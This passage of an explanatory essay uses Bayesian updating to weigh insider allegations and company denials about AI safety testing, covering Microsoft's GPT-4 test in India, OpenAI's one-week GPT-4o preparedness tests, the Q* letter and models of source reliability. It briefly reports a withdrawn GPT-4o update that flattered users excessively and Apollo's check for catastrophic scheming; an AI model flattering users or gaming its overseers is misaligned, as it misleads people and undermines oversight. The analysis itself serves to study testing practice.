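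The figure of 0.36 applies to an observer who knows only that the company denied the story. If she can also see that the company gave only a general denial, her probability of a lapse would instead rise from 0.40 to 0.87. On the same numbers, half of the guilty companies give only a general denial (0.80 minus 0.30), compared with 5% of the innocent ones (0.95 minus 0.90), which is a ratio of 10 in favour of the lapse.

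This is too harsh on most real companies, because lawyers often stop an innocent client from discussing details. If 40% of innocent companies give only a general denial for this reason, the ratio falls to 1.25 and she ends at 0.45. A vague denial then doesn't help the company, but it is only weak evidence against it.

### After a false denial

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to Madhyamam, the confirmation came after a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. If that is right, the denial stood for almost two years. A reader who had lowered their estimate from 0.40 to 0.18 in June 2024 would have had little reason to raise it during that time.

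To decide how much to trust the next specific denial from the same press office, she could imagine two kinds of office. A careful one checks before it speaks and issues a false specific denial in 10% of cases where the lapse is real, while a careless or dishonest one does so in 70%. Both deny false allegations 90% of the time. If she starts with a two-thirds probability that the office is careful, the average probability of a specific denial when the lapse is real is 0.30, the figure used above.

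Careless offices issue false denials seven times as often as careful ones, so one false denial lowers her odds that the office is careful from 2 to 1 to 2 to 7, a probability of 0.22. She should now expect a specific denial with probability 0.57 if the next reported lapse is real, which raises the denial's likelihood ratio from 0.33 to 0.63. That denial would lower her probability that the lapse is real from 0.40 to 0.30, about half as large a drop as the first denial produced, from 0.40 to 0.18.

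The observer can discount Microsoft's next denial without deciding whether Shaw lied, because she only wants to know how reliable the office's denials are. His denial may have been hearsay too, since a spokesman learns the facts from lawyers and product managers, who ask the engineers. If Microsoft explained how the error happened and what it had changed since, she could give its denials more weight again, though not as much as before.

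The discount is also specific to Microsoft's press office, so it gives her very little reason to doubt a denial from OpenAI, which has its own staff and record.

### What the confirmation left open

Kokotajlo claimed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India and that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, covers only the use of GPT-4. Suppose the observer's 0.40 probability of a lapse came from a 0.60 chance that the test used GPT-4 and a two-thirds chance, if it did, that nobody had approved it. Once Microsoft admits using GPT-4, the 0.60 becomes 1 and her probability of a lapse rises to 0.67. The admission is excellent evidence, since a company gains nothing by inventing it, but it still leaves a one-third chance that there was no lapse.

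The rest has to come from people inside OpenAI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based the New Yorker investigation on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam reports that the investigation concluded the test bypassed the board. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes its account of how OpenAI's directors found out. An employee took director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

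These accounts should raise the probability of a lapse well above 0.67, but by less than three independent reports would. Kokotajlo, Hilton and McCauley's informant all worked at OpenAI and may have learned of the matter from the same few people. Multiplying together a ratio of 5.8 for each of them would give almost 200, but that would be justified only if each had learned of it separately. The employee's word "breach" also suggests that somebody at OpenAI regarded the test as a violation at the time, well before journalists or lawyers took an interest.

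The retellings also disagree on details that affect who is to blame. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, yet the test was "not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time". These claims are hard to reconcile unless, for example, junior staff gave the advice. If Altman did not know about the test, his silence at that meeting was innocent. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about his brief removal in November 2023, says he failed to tell the directors about the test, which implies that he knew.

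It is also debatable whether the rules required approval. According to Microsoft, the board reviewed models before their first release or downstream deployment. An employee could reasonably say that giving a model to members of the public in India is a release, but Microsoft might reply that a limited trial is part of development. The New Yorker, as quoted by Zvi, calls the safety review "required", but the observer would need the board rules in force in 2022 to be sure.

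Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the board's review doesn't settle this either. The review could have taken place after the India test and before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, which would make both Microsoft's statement and Kokotajlo's claim true.

Even a proven lapse would be weaker evidence about OpenAI than about Microsoft, which ran the test. It would count against OpenAI mainly by showing that its partner could ignore the joint board and that little happened afterwards. When the observer updates her confidence in OpenAI's own testing, she should probably use a smaller ratio than the 6 she applied to a developer's own skipped test.

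### Testimony under oath

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI in its early years, sued it in 2024. He argued that it had abandoned its charitable goals and improperly become a for-profit company. Several former insiders gave sworn evidence in the trial, held in Oakland in May 2026.

An oath mainly affects honesty, because a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury, so fewer people should be willing to make a false accusation. If the chance of a false accusation drops from 5% to 2%, and the chance of a true one stays at 60%, the likelihood ratio rises from 12 to 30. An oath gives much less assurance that the witness was in a position to know, because someone who sincerely repeats a mistaken rumour has not committed perjury. American courts address this by generally requiring witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe and by restricting hearsay.

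Cross-examination tests a witness's access to the facts and memory of them, as well as honesty. The opposing lawyer can ask how the witness knows something, has a motive to find mistakes, and often has the emails that would reveal them. But cross-examination strengthens only the claims the lawyer attacks.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. AIChief reports that she also said the model itself posed no significant risk, and that she wanted to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and her admission that the risk was low did not help them, so it makes the rest of her testimony more believable.

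The reported cross-examination dealt with subjects other than the India test. Piedmont Exedra describes questions about whether OpenAI needed large amounts of computing power, and AIChief mentions that OpenAI's lawyers drew out her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her answer on xAI slightly favours OpenAI's testing in general. Opposing lawyers may leave a claim alone because it is true, or because attacking it would draw the jury's attention to it.

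How much Campbell's sworn testimony adds to Kokotajlo's account depends on how she learned what happened. If she dealt with the board's reviews herself, her testimony is nearly firsthand evidence. If she heard the story from colleagues, as he did, it is mostly evidence that people at OpenAI believed the story.

Murati's testimony concerned a different model. In a video deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the head of legal, and found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's.

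This is much better evidence than a rumour, but it supports only some of the conclusions people drew from it. Murati heard Altman's statement herself and learned the legal team's position from Kwon, the person best placed to know it. But she could not observe whether Altman was lying or had misunderstood his lawyers, and her account of the conversation does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review.

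OpenAI says the model did go through the board. Both accounts can be true, since the review may have happened because Murati checked with Kwon. If so, there was no lapse, and an observer who had counted one against OpenAI should stop counting it. The observer should still be somewhat less confident in OpenAI's testing, because the review would have depended on one executive deciding to double-check what the chief executive had told her.

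OpenAI's answer is also a specific denial, but the company's record on such statements is mixed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The question about GPT-4 Turbo also concerns what the safety board had approved, so the observer should give OpenAI's answer less weight than she would normally give a specific denial until she sees a dated record of the review.

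Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. But KultureGeek notes that she publicly supported Altman's return in November 2023, which makes a long-standing grudge less likely.

At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, what a board of directors should make of that. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. He would have given the same answer whether or not the review had taken place, so his testimony should not change anyone's probability that it had.

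The jury's verdict is weak evidence about the safety reviews for a similar reason. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. OpenAI replied that he was trying to undermine a competitor. Jurors could decide Musk's claims for either side without deciding whether the board had approved the India test or whether Altman had misled Murati. For example, they could reject a claim because Musk had brought it too late.

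## The week of testing before GPT-4o

Microsoft at first denied the main fact about its India test. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it had released that May to power ChatGPT. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted some parts of the story and disputed others, so an observer needs a separate probability for each part.

The story, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, relied on three people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The tests came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Testers fitted them into one week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI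 had already invited staff to a launch party. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch. After the story appeared, a group of senators wrote to OpenAI.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, said that one week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had begun dry runs a few weeks before the launch and had booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time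 in future.

### Four claims in one story

The dispute involves at least four claims:

- Duration: OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests in about a week.
- Pressure: its leaders kept to the launch date although staff wanted more time.
- Inadequacy: with more time, the testers would have given the model a higher risk rating.
- Harm: somebody has used GPT-4o to do serious damage of the kind the tests look for.

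How long the testing lasted is the easiest question to settle, because people on opposite sides agree about it. Lawyers call a statement that hurts the speaker's own side an admission against interest. Such a statement is strong evidence because people rarely make it when it is false. If OpenAI had spent two months on these tests, its representative would almost certainly have said so.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a probability of 0.10 that OpenAI squeezed the tests into a week, and gives the Post's sources a likelihood ratio of 10. Her probability rises to 0.53. If a company would admit to a week with probability 0.50 when it is true and 0.01 when it is not, the admission has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises her probability to 0.98, even though she has seen no documents.

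Companies sometimes concede a small point to make a larger denial more believable, and OpenAI may have known that the Post already had the figure. These possibilities only explain why OpenAI would admit something true. It would still have no reason to invent an embarrassing fact, so the ratio remains high.

However, the admission covers less than "one week of safety testing" suggests. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, that it ran Preparedness evaluations throughout development and a final sweep before launch. Outside testers had been trying out early snapshots since March. The week was probably the final round of catastrophic-risk tests, with other safety work before and after it.

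OpenAI conceded only part of the claim about pressure. The representative said "Let's not do it again", but added that top executives fully supported his team. The party invitations are good evidence that the date was fixed, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, because under the fallback plan it could have launched an older version on the same day and still held the party. But that plan depended on someone recognising a bad result in time, and the preparedness team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

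The two sides disagree, however, about whether the testing was adequate. OpenAI would probably call the week sufficient whether or not it was, and exhausted testers who had asked for more time would probably call the process a failure in either case. If the testers' verdict has a ratio of 1.3 and the company's 0.8, the two almost cancel out. Neither side could observe whether the week was enough, because that depends on what further testing would have found.

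The observer can still use the length of the testing to judge whether it was inadequate. Suppose week-long tests miss something important with probability 0.25, and longer tests with probability 0.08. Under Jeffrey's rule, her probability that the testing was inadequate then rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

Nobody in the Post's story alleged any harm, and the employees dismayed by the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass. This is also an admission against interest, this time from the critics, and it suggests that they objected to how OpenAI ran the tests and did not think the model itself was dangerous.

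The table gives illustrative probabilities for all four claims.

| Claim | OpenAI's position | Before the story | After the story and OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Conceded | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pressure | Partly conceded | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Inadequacy | Disputed | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Harm | Nobody alleged any | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Readers who see the headline that OpenAI "failed its first test" may make a single update for all of these claims. A reader who believes the headline and gives every claim a probability of 0.90 overstates the chance of harm about eightyfold. A reader who changes nothing because OpenAI disputes the story leaves the probability of the reported duration at 0.10, even though OpenAI has confirmed it.

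Some headlines made this mistake easier than others. Futurism used the quotation about failing at the process as its headline, which is easy to read as a statement about the model. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) kept to the duration and the deadline in its headline, which OpenAI had largely conceded.

The concessions also don't establish a lapse, which requires a broken promise. OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous testing, but the Post's account of that pledge mentions no minimum number of days. A rushed test that met the framework's requirements would be poor practice but not a lapse.

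### What would show whether a week was enough

A retest would be the best evidence of whether a week of testing was enough. Testers would run the same tests on the version OpenAI launched, with several more weeks to work, and see whether the risk rating changed.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) describe something similar in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said that safety teams had nine days to test GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time, but she said the date could not move, because OpenAI wanted to announce the model the day before a Google event. By the launch, the teams had preliminarily judged the model safe but had not entirely finished or verified the testing.

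According to one source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated the model "medium" and had said it would not release a model rated "high". OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

In this reply, OpenAI also admits that later tests produced higher ratings, so the observer no longer has to rely on an anonymous source for that. She still has to decide which tests were wrong. If later tests would produce a higher rating with probability 0.50 when the first round had missed something and 0.20 when it had not, her probability that the testing was inadequate rises from 0.25 to about 0.45. OpenAI could lower it again by publishing a description of the flaw in the later tests and the results of a corrected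 run.

The system card contains neither. It shows that the original rating was close to a lower boundary, the one between low and medium. OpenAI compared political articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put its text "marginally" into the medium category.

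OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of the model's voice more thoroughly, with more than 3,800 participants. It surveyed them again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted, so the study could hardly have fitted into the week before the launch. OpenAI had time for it because it had delayed the voice feature, as Held said. This supports her account, and it also shows that a one-week schedule excludes tests that need a follow-up a week later.

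METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning gaming its overseers in pursuit of a goal. These results are some evidence that the rushed tests did not miss a dangerous level of autonomy, but they don't address persuasion, which is the subject of the dispute.

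Later system cards may not help with it either. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. That is evidence about harm, but a model can turn out to be harmless even if it was tested carelessly. A model can also turn out to be harmful after careful testing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style without explicitly mentioning flattery, and it launched the update although some of them thought the model seemed slightly "off". More days of the same testing might not have helped. This failure doesn't tell the observer much about May 2024, since it involved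 a different version of the model and different tests.

### The 2025 report on shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The complaints now concerned o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week.

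Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* presented this as part of a pattern and retold the story of the launch party. The new report is evidence about how OpenAI treats testing in general. It is not a second observation of what happened in May 2024, so it should leave the four probabilities for GPT-4o almost unchanged.

Suppose the observer had thought it equally likely that the GPT-4o rush was a habit or an exception caused by Google's event. If the chance of such a report appearing within a year was 0.60 given a habit and 0.15 given an exception, she should raise her probability of a habit from 0.50 to 0.80. But the same few people may have spoken to both newspapers, and they might complain about any launch. If that raises the 0.15 to 0.30, her probability should rise only to 0.67. The Financial Times also described the experience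 of outside testing groups, which makes it less likely that the complaints all came from the same circle of employees.

The new report matters more because Held had promised more time, so another rushed week would be much closer to a lapse than the first. But the report does not prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because Held was talking about the preparedness team's tests, and the testers who had less than a week may have worked for outside groups.

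The comparison with the past is also less clear than "months to days" suggests. The Financial Times said that testers had six months with GPT-4. This is plausible, since the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI recruited outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the release. But those experts worked with early versions and unfinished safeguards. OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, days before the release. Counting from the first test of any version therefore gives a far longer period than counting from the arrival of the final one.

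Windows Central, citing the same report, says testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. This is a stronger argument for long tests, since a one-week test would presumably have missed those capabilities. Testers of later models know better where to look, so they may find the same problems faster, though perhaps not new ones.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases, alongside "deep dives" by experts. If software now does in a day what used to take people a month, a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But automation does less to speed up studies with human participants or help staff think through a surprising result.

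The most useful criticism in the report hardly depends on how long testing took, and an observer can check it by comparing a public promise with a public document, so the reliability of anonymous sources matters much less. OpenAI had committed to training its models further and testing these customised versions to see how much a malicious user could get out of them. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the company was not following through, "the public deserves to know". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gives a result from such testing for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of testing and that it documents its methods openly.

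### How developers report testing time

Some researchers now want developers to publish the figures that the two newspapers had to get from insiders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to say how long their safety teams had to interpret the results before release. To get full credit, a developer must give at least a rough number, such as a count of days. The standard cites the two newspaper stories as examples of what has happened in past releases, but it doesn't separate what OpenAI conceded from what it disputed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a timeline of test runs and for any results that came from a version other than the released one. If developers followed both, an observer could check most claims about duration without an insider.

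*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites Anthropic's own documents to report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. This supports the critics of the GPT-4o schedule, although OpenAI's own staff could prepare in advance in ways that outsiders often can't. Short access also seems common in the industry, so a one-week test is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

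Longer access makes the checkpoint problem worse, because a model may change significantly in the last 20 working days before its release. A count of days is even harder to interpret when testing happens during training, which OpenAI offered to outside groups in September 2026. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had not yet set terms of access.

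Under a June 2026 order, the United States government asks developers for access to test a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Participation is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place. Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review.

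## The reported Q* letter of November 2023

A Reuters story from November 2023 has held up less well than the Washington Post's 2024 story about GPT-4o, much of which OpenAI conceded. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned on 21 November. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. People close to the board soon denied that it had received such a letter.

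The story was about what an AI system could do, and nobody in it alleged that OpenAI had skipped a safety test. It still matters here because an observer has to decide how to respond when later evidence doesn't support an insider's account, and how far to trust the next insider.

### The story and the denials

Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") that could solve maths problems at the level of grade-school students. Some at OpenAI hoped it was a step towards artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. The two sources called the letter a key development before the dismissal, but only one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters said that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers had not answered its questions, and that it could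 not verify what Q* could do.

The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) then cited a person familiar with the matter who said the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. A week later, in The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people who knew the board's thinking said the same and added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written a letter.

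Reuters also weakened part of its original story when revising it. According to The Verge, Reuters had reported that Mira Murati told employees a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". In a later version, one source says only that a message to staff acknowledged Q* and a letter. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. If so, somebody may have mistaken her description of the reports for confirmation of them.

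The anonymous sources on both sides probably had access to different facts. A researcher could know whether colleagues had drafted a letter, while a director would know whether it arrived and whether it influenced her vote. *Before CEO Altman's firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, the South China Morning Post's copy of the Reuters story, says the researchers sent the letter, while the other version says they wrote it. If the researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors, Reuters' sources could have been right that the letter existed but wrong about its effect.

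### What the directors said under oath

Some of the people who dismissed Altman explained why at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Helen Toner, then a director, said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She said the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, confided his concerns. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had demonstrated Q* internally only shortly before the dismissal, so his concerns probably came first.

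Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that she had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times. She would have had less reason to ask if she knew that an alarming letter had prompted it, though she might have known of a letter and thought it a poor reason.

This testimony is strong evidence against the claim that the letter was a major reason for the dismissal. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gave that claim a probability of 0.40 after reading the Reuters report. Suppose also that a director summarising her reasons under oath would omit the letter with probability 0.15 if it had been a major reason and 0.90 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then one sixth, and the observer's probability falls to 0.10.

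The testimony counts much less against the claim that the letter was one grievance among many, because a pattern with no single cause could include such a letter. The testimony also doesn't show whether anyone wrote a letter. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's suit, but the verdict is no better evidence about the letter than about the safety reviews. The most dramatic claim in the Reuters story has not held up, but it would be too strong to call the story false.

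### A source who may be guessing

The worked examples so far have set the source's reliability in advance. Readers of the Q* story couldn't do that, because they knew only what Reuters had printed about the two sources. The strangeness of the claim was one of their few clues to whether those sources were reliable.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this situation in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports a lapse with probability a, whether or not there was one.

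This example uses the illustrative values r = 0.5 and a = 0.2. If the lapse happened, every reliable source and a fifth of the unreliable ones will report it, so the observer will hear "lapse" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If it didn't happen, only a fifth of the unreliable sources will report it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60 / 0.10 = 6.

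The same report also changes her trust in the source. Write h for her prior probability of a lapse. A reliable source says "lapse" only when there is one, so she expects to hear it from a reliable source with probability h, and from an unreliable source with probability a. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds that the source is reliable = old odds × h/a

Trust therefore rises only when h is greater than a, meaning the observer thought a lapse more likely than a baseless allegation from an unreliable source. The table shows the results for observers who initially trust the source equally but have different opinions of the developer.

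| Prior probability of a lapse | After the report | Trust in the source, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The observer in the first row is right to believe the claim more and trust the claimant less. A surprising allegation is some evidence that something surprising happened, and stronger evidence that the person making it is unreliable.

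However, she must not discount the report twice. Her probability of 0.057 already allows for the possibility that the source is guessing. If she notices that her trust in the source has fallen to 0.05 and recalculates the report's ratio with that figure, the ratio drops from 6 to 1.25 and her probability of a lapse ends at about 0.012. She has then counted the claim's implausibility both in her prior and in her opinion of the source. People probably make this mistake often, because distrusting a source whose claim is hard to believe, and then ignoring the claim, seems like ordinary caution.

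### How trust in a developer can shut out its critics

Observers can legitimately apply the lower trust to the employee's next allegation if it concerns something else. Suppose he reports a separate lapse on a different model, and each observer has the same prior for this lapse as she had for the earlier one. The observer who started at 0.01 now gives his report a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so her probability of the new lapse rises to 0.012. The observer who started at 0.50 gives it a ratio of 13.5 and ends at 0.93. Both began with the same opinion of the employee, heard the same reports and calculated correctly.

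The trusting observer may go further and conclude that employees who talk to newspapers are unreliable as a group. Her trust in every later critic then starts near 0.05, even if that critic has never met the first one. No number of separate allegations will change her beliefs much unless somebody publishes a document.

This is a serious danger if her prior of 0.01 came mostly from the developer's own publications. She would be using the company's account of its testing to dismiss the people best placed to contradict it. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) studies such traps, in which a person's background beliefs and the testimony she accepts support each other. The usual Bayesian remedy is to assess the sources as well, judging each by its consistency, predictive accuracy and agreement with other sources. The paper argues that this can fail when a speaker wants to keep his audience, because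 he can attack the other sources too. A company that answers every allegation by questioning the critic's motives can have this effect on its admirers.

The observer can protect herself by basing her prior on something other than the developer's word, such as outside evaluations or the rate of lapses at comparable companies. A prior of 0.01 is a strong claim, since it means that 99 releases in 100 involve no lapse. With a more cautious prior of 0.10, the employee's second allegation would still have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and would raise the probability of the new lapse to 0.28.

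An observer who is hostile to the developer and starts at a probability of 0.50 has the opposite problem. She trusts each new critic more because he confirms what she half believed, although nobody has checked his claims.

Two observers' beliefs can also diverge when they agree about the developer and disagree only about whom to trust. Henderson and Gebharter (2021) argue in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that different starting views of source reliability are enough to polarise Bayesian observers. As an illustration in the same model, suppose two people both give a lapse a probability of 0.20. An employee alleges the lapse and the company denies it, and an unreliable company would deny it with probability 0.90 whatever the facts. One person trusts the employee at 0.80 and the company at 0.20, so her probability of a lapse rises to 0.80. The other trusts the employee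 at 0.10 and the company at 0.80, so his falls to 0.07.

### Sources who get it backwards

In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the worst possible source is a guesser, so an allegation can never make a lapse less likely. The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model without this limit. His observer distributes her probability over every degree of reliability, from a source who is always right, through one who guesses, to one who is always wrong, and revises that distribution after each report.

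The average of the spread determines how the next report affects her. If she thinks the employee is right 75% of the time, his allegation has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she thinks he is right only 25% of the time, the ratio is one third, so she treats his allegation as evidence that the company ran the test, and her prior of 0.10 falls to 0.036.

Olsson and others have used the model to simulate networks of people. In the version in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), simulated people assert a claim or its opposite only when they are confident enough, and they update both their belief in the claim and their trust in each source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) report in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that these groups typically split into opposing camps.

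A likelihood ratio below 1 is very hard to justify for an insider's report. It would mean that the employee was more likely to allege a skipped test if the company had run the test than if it had not. A grudge is not enough to make that true, because a resentful employee who ignores the facts is equally likely to make the allegation in either case, and one who knows of a real lapse has every reason to report it. An observer who finds an allegation reassuring is probably reacting to the speaker and should set the ratio no lower than 1.

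### Revising trust without a track record

Both models let an observer judge a source by whether his claims fit what she already believes. Researchers have tested how well this works by simulating sources whose reliability they had set. Each simulated observer received ten reports from one source. The observers who revised their trust after every report were hardly more accurate than an observer who assumed throughout that the source was right two-thirds of the time. They could not detect a consistent liar because they trusted him at first, and his later lies then agreed with his earlier ones and with what they had come to believe.

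Observers using Olsson's model estimated a source's reliability better when they knew how often the claim was true, but their beliefs about the claim became only slightly more accurate. When the claim was almost always true or almost always false, they nearly ignored the reports. The researchers concluded that neither model can produce a sound estimate of reliability with no information to start from.

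Learning what happened is much more informative. In the example with r = 0.5 and a = 0.2, suppose the log is released after the employee's allegation. If it proves the lapse, trust in him rises from 0.50 to 0.83, whatever the observer's prior probability of a lapse was. If it disproves the lapse, trust falls to zero, because reliable sources in the model never make mistakes.

This last result is too harsh on people. An honest employee who misread one log, or who corrected herself the next day, would permanently count as a guesser. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* uses a milder definition, in which a source can be better than a guesser without always telling the truth. Suppose a good source would allege a real lapse with probability 0.90 and a non-existent one with probability 0.05. The report's ratio then drops from 6 to 4.4, and a disproved allegation lowers trust from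 0.50 to 0.20 instead of to zero.

Even that figure would be too low for Reuters' two sources. Nobody has disproved everything they said, and the claim with the most evidence against it concerned the directors' motives, which the sources may have known only second-hand. In any case, the next anonymous employee to talk about OpenAI will probably be a different person.

### What people do in experiments

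Ordinary people revise their opinions of a claim and its source together. Collins and colleagues gave participants short texts in which someone made a likely or unlikely statement. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended Valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, some participants rated how convincing the statement was before and after learning who had made it, while others rated the person's reliability before and after learning what the person had said.

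Among 99 participants, recruited largely through Lund University, a reliable source made a statement 1.84 points more convincing and an unreliable source made it 0.72 points less convincing. When the experiment was repeated with 79 online participants, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. Participants were therefore willing to treat an unreliable source's statement as evidence against what it claimed, as Olsson's model allows. The materials may have encouraged this, since describing a source as a "drug addict" invites contempt as well as doubt.

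The likelihood of a statement had a smaller and less consistent effect on how reliable participants judged its source to be. In the first round, with 131 participants, likely statements raised the source's reliability by 0.45 points and unlikely ones lowered it by 1.12. In the repetition, with 79 participants, likely statements raised it by 0.51, but unlikely ones lowered it by only 0.20, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect.

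Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, studied a situation closer to that of a newspaper reader. They told 100 people the historical rate of British stock market crashes, 5%, and asked how likely a crash was within six months. The average answer was 29%, and the average trust in economists was 0.64. When an economist then said she was certain a crash was coming, participants thought a crash more likely but trusted her less, as the model predicts for an improbable claim. Their trust recovered as two more economists said the same. In a second scenario, about a likely rise in Norway's salmon population, trust in the biologists hardly changed.

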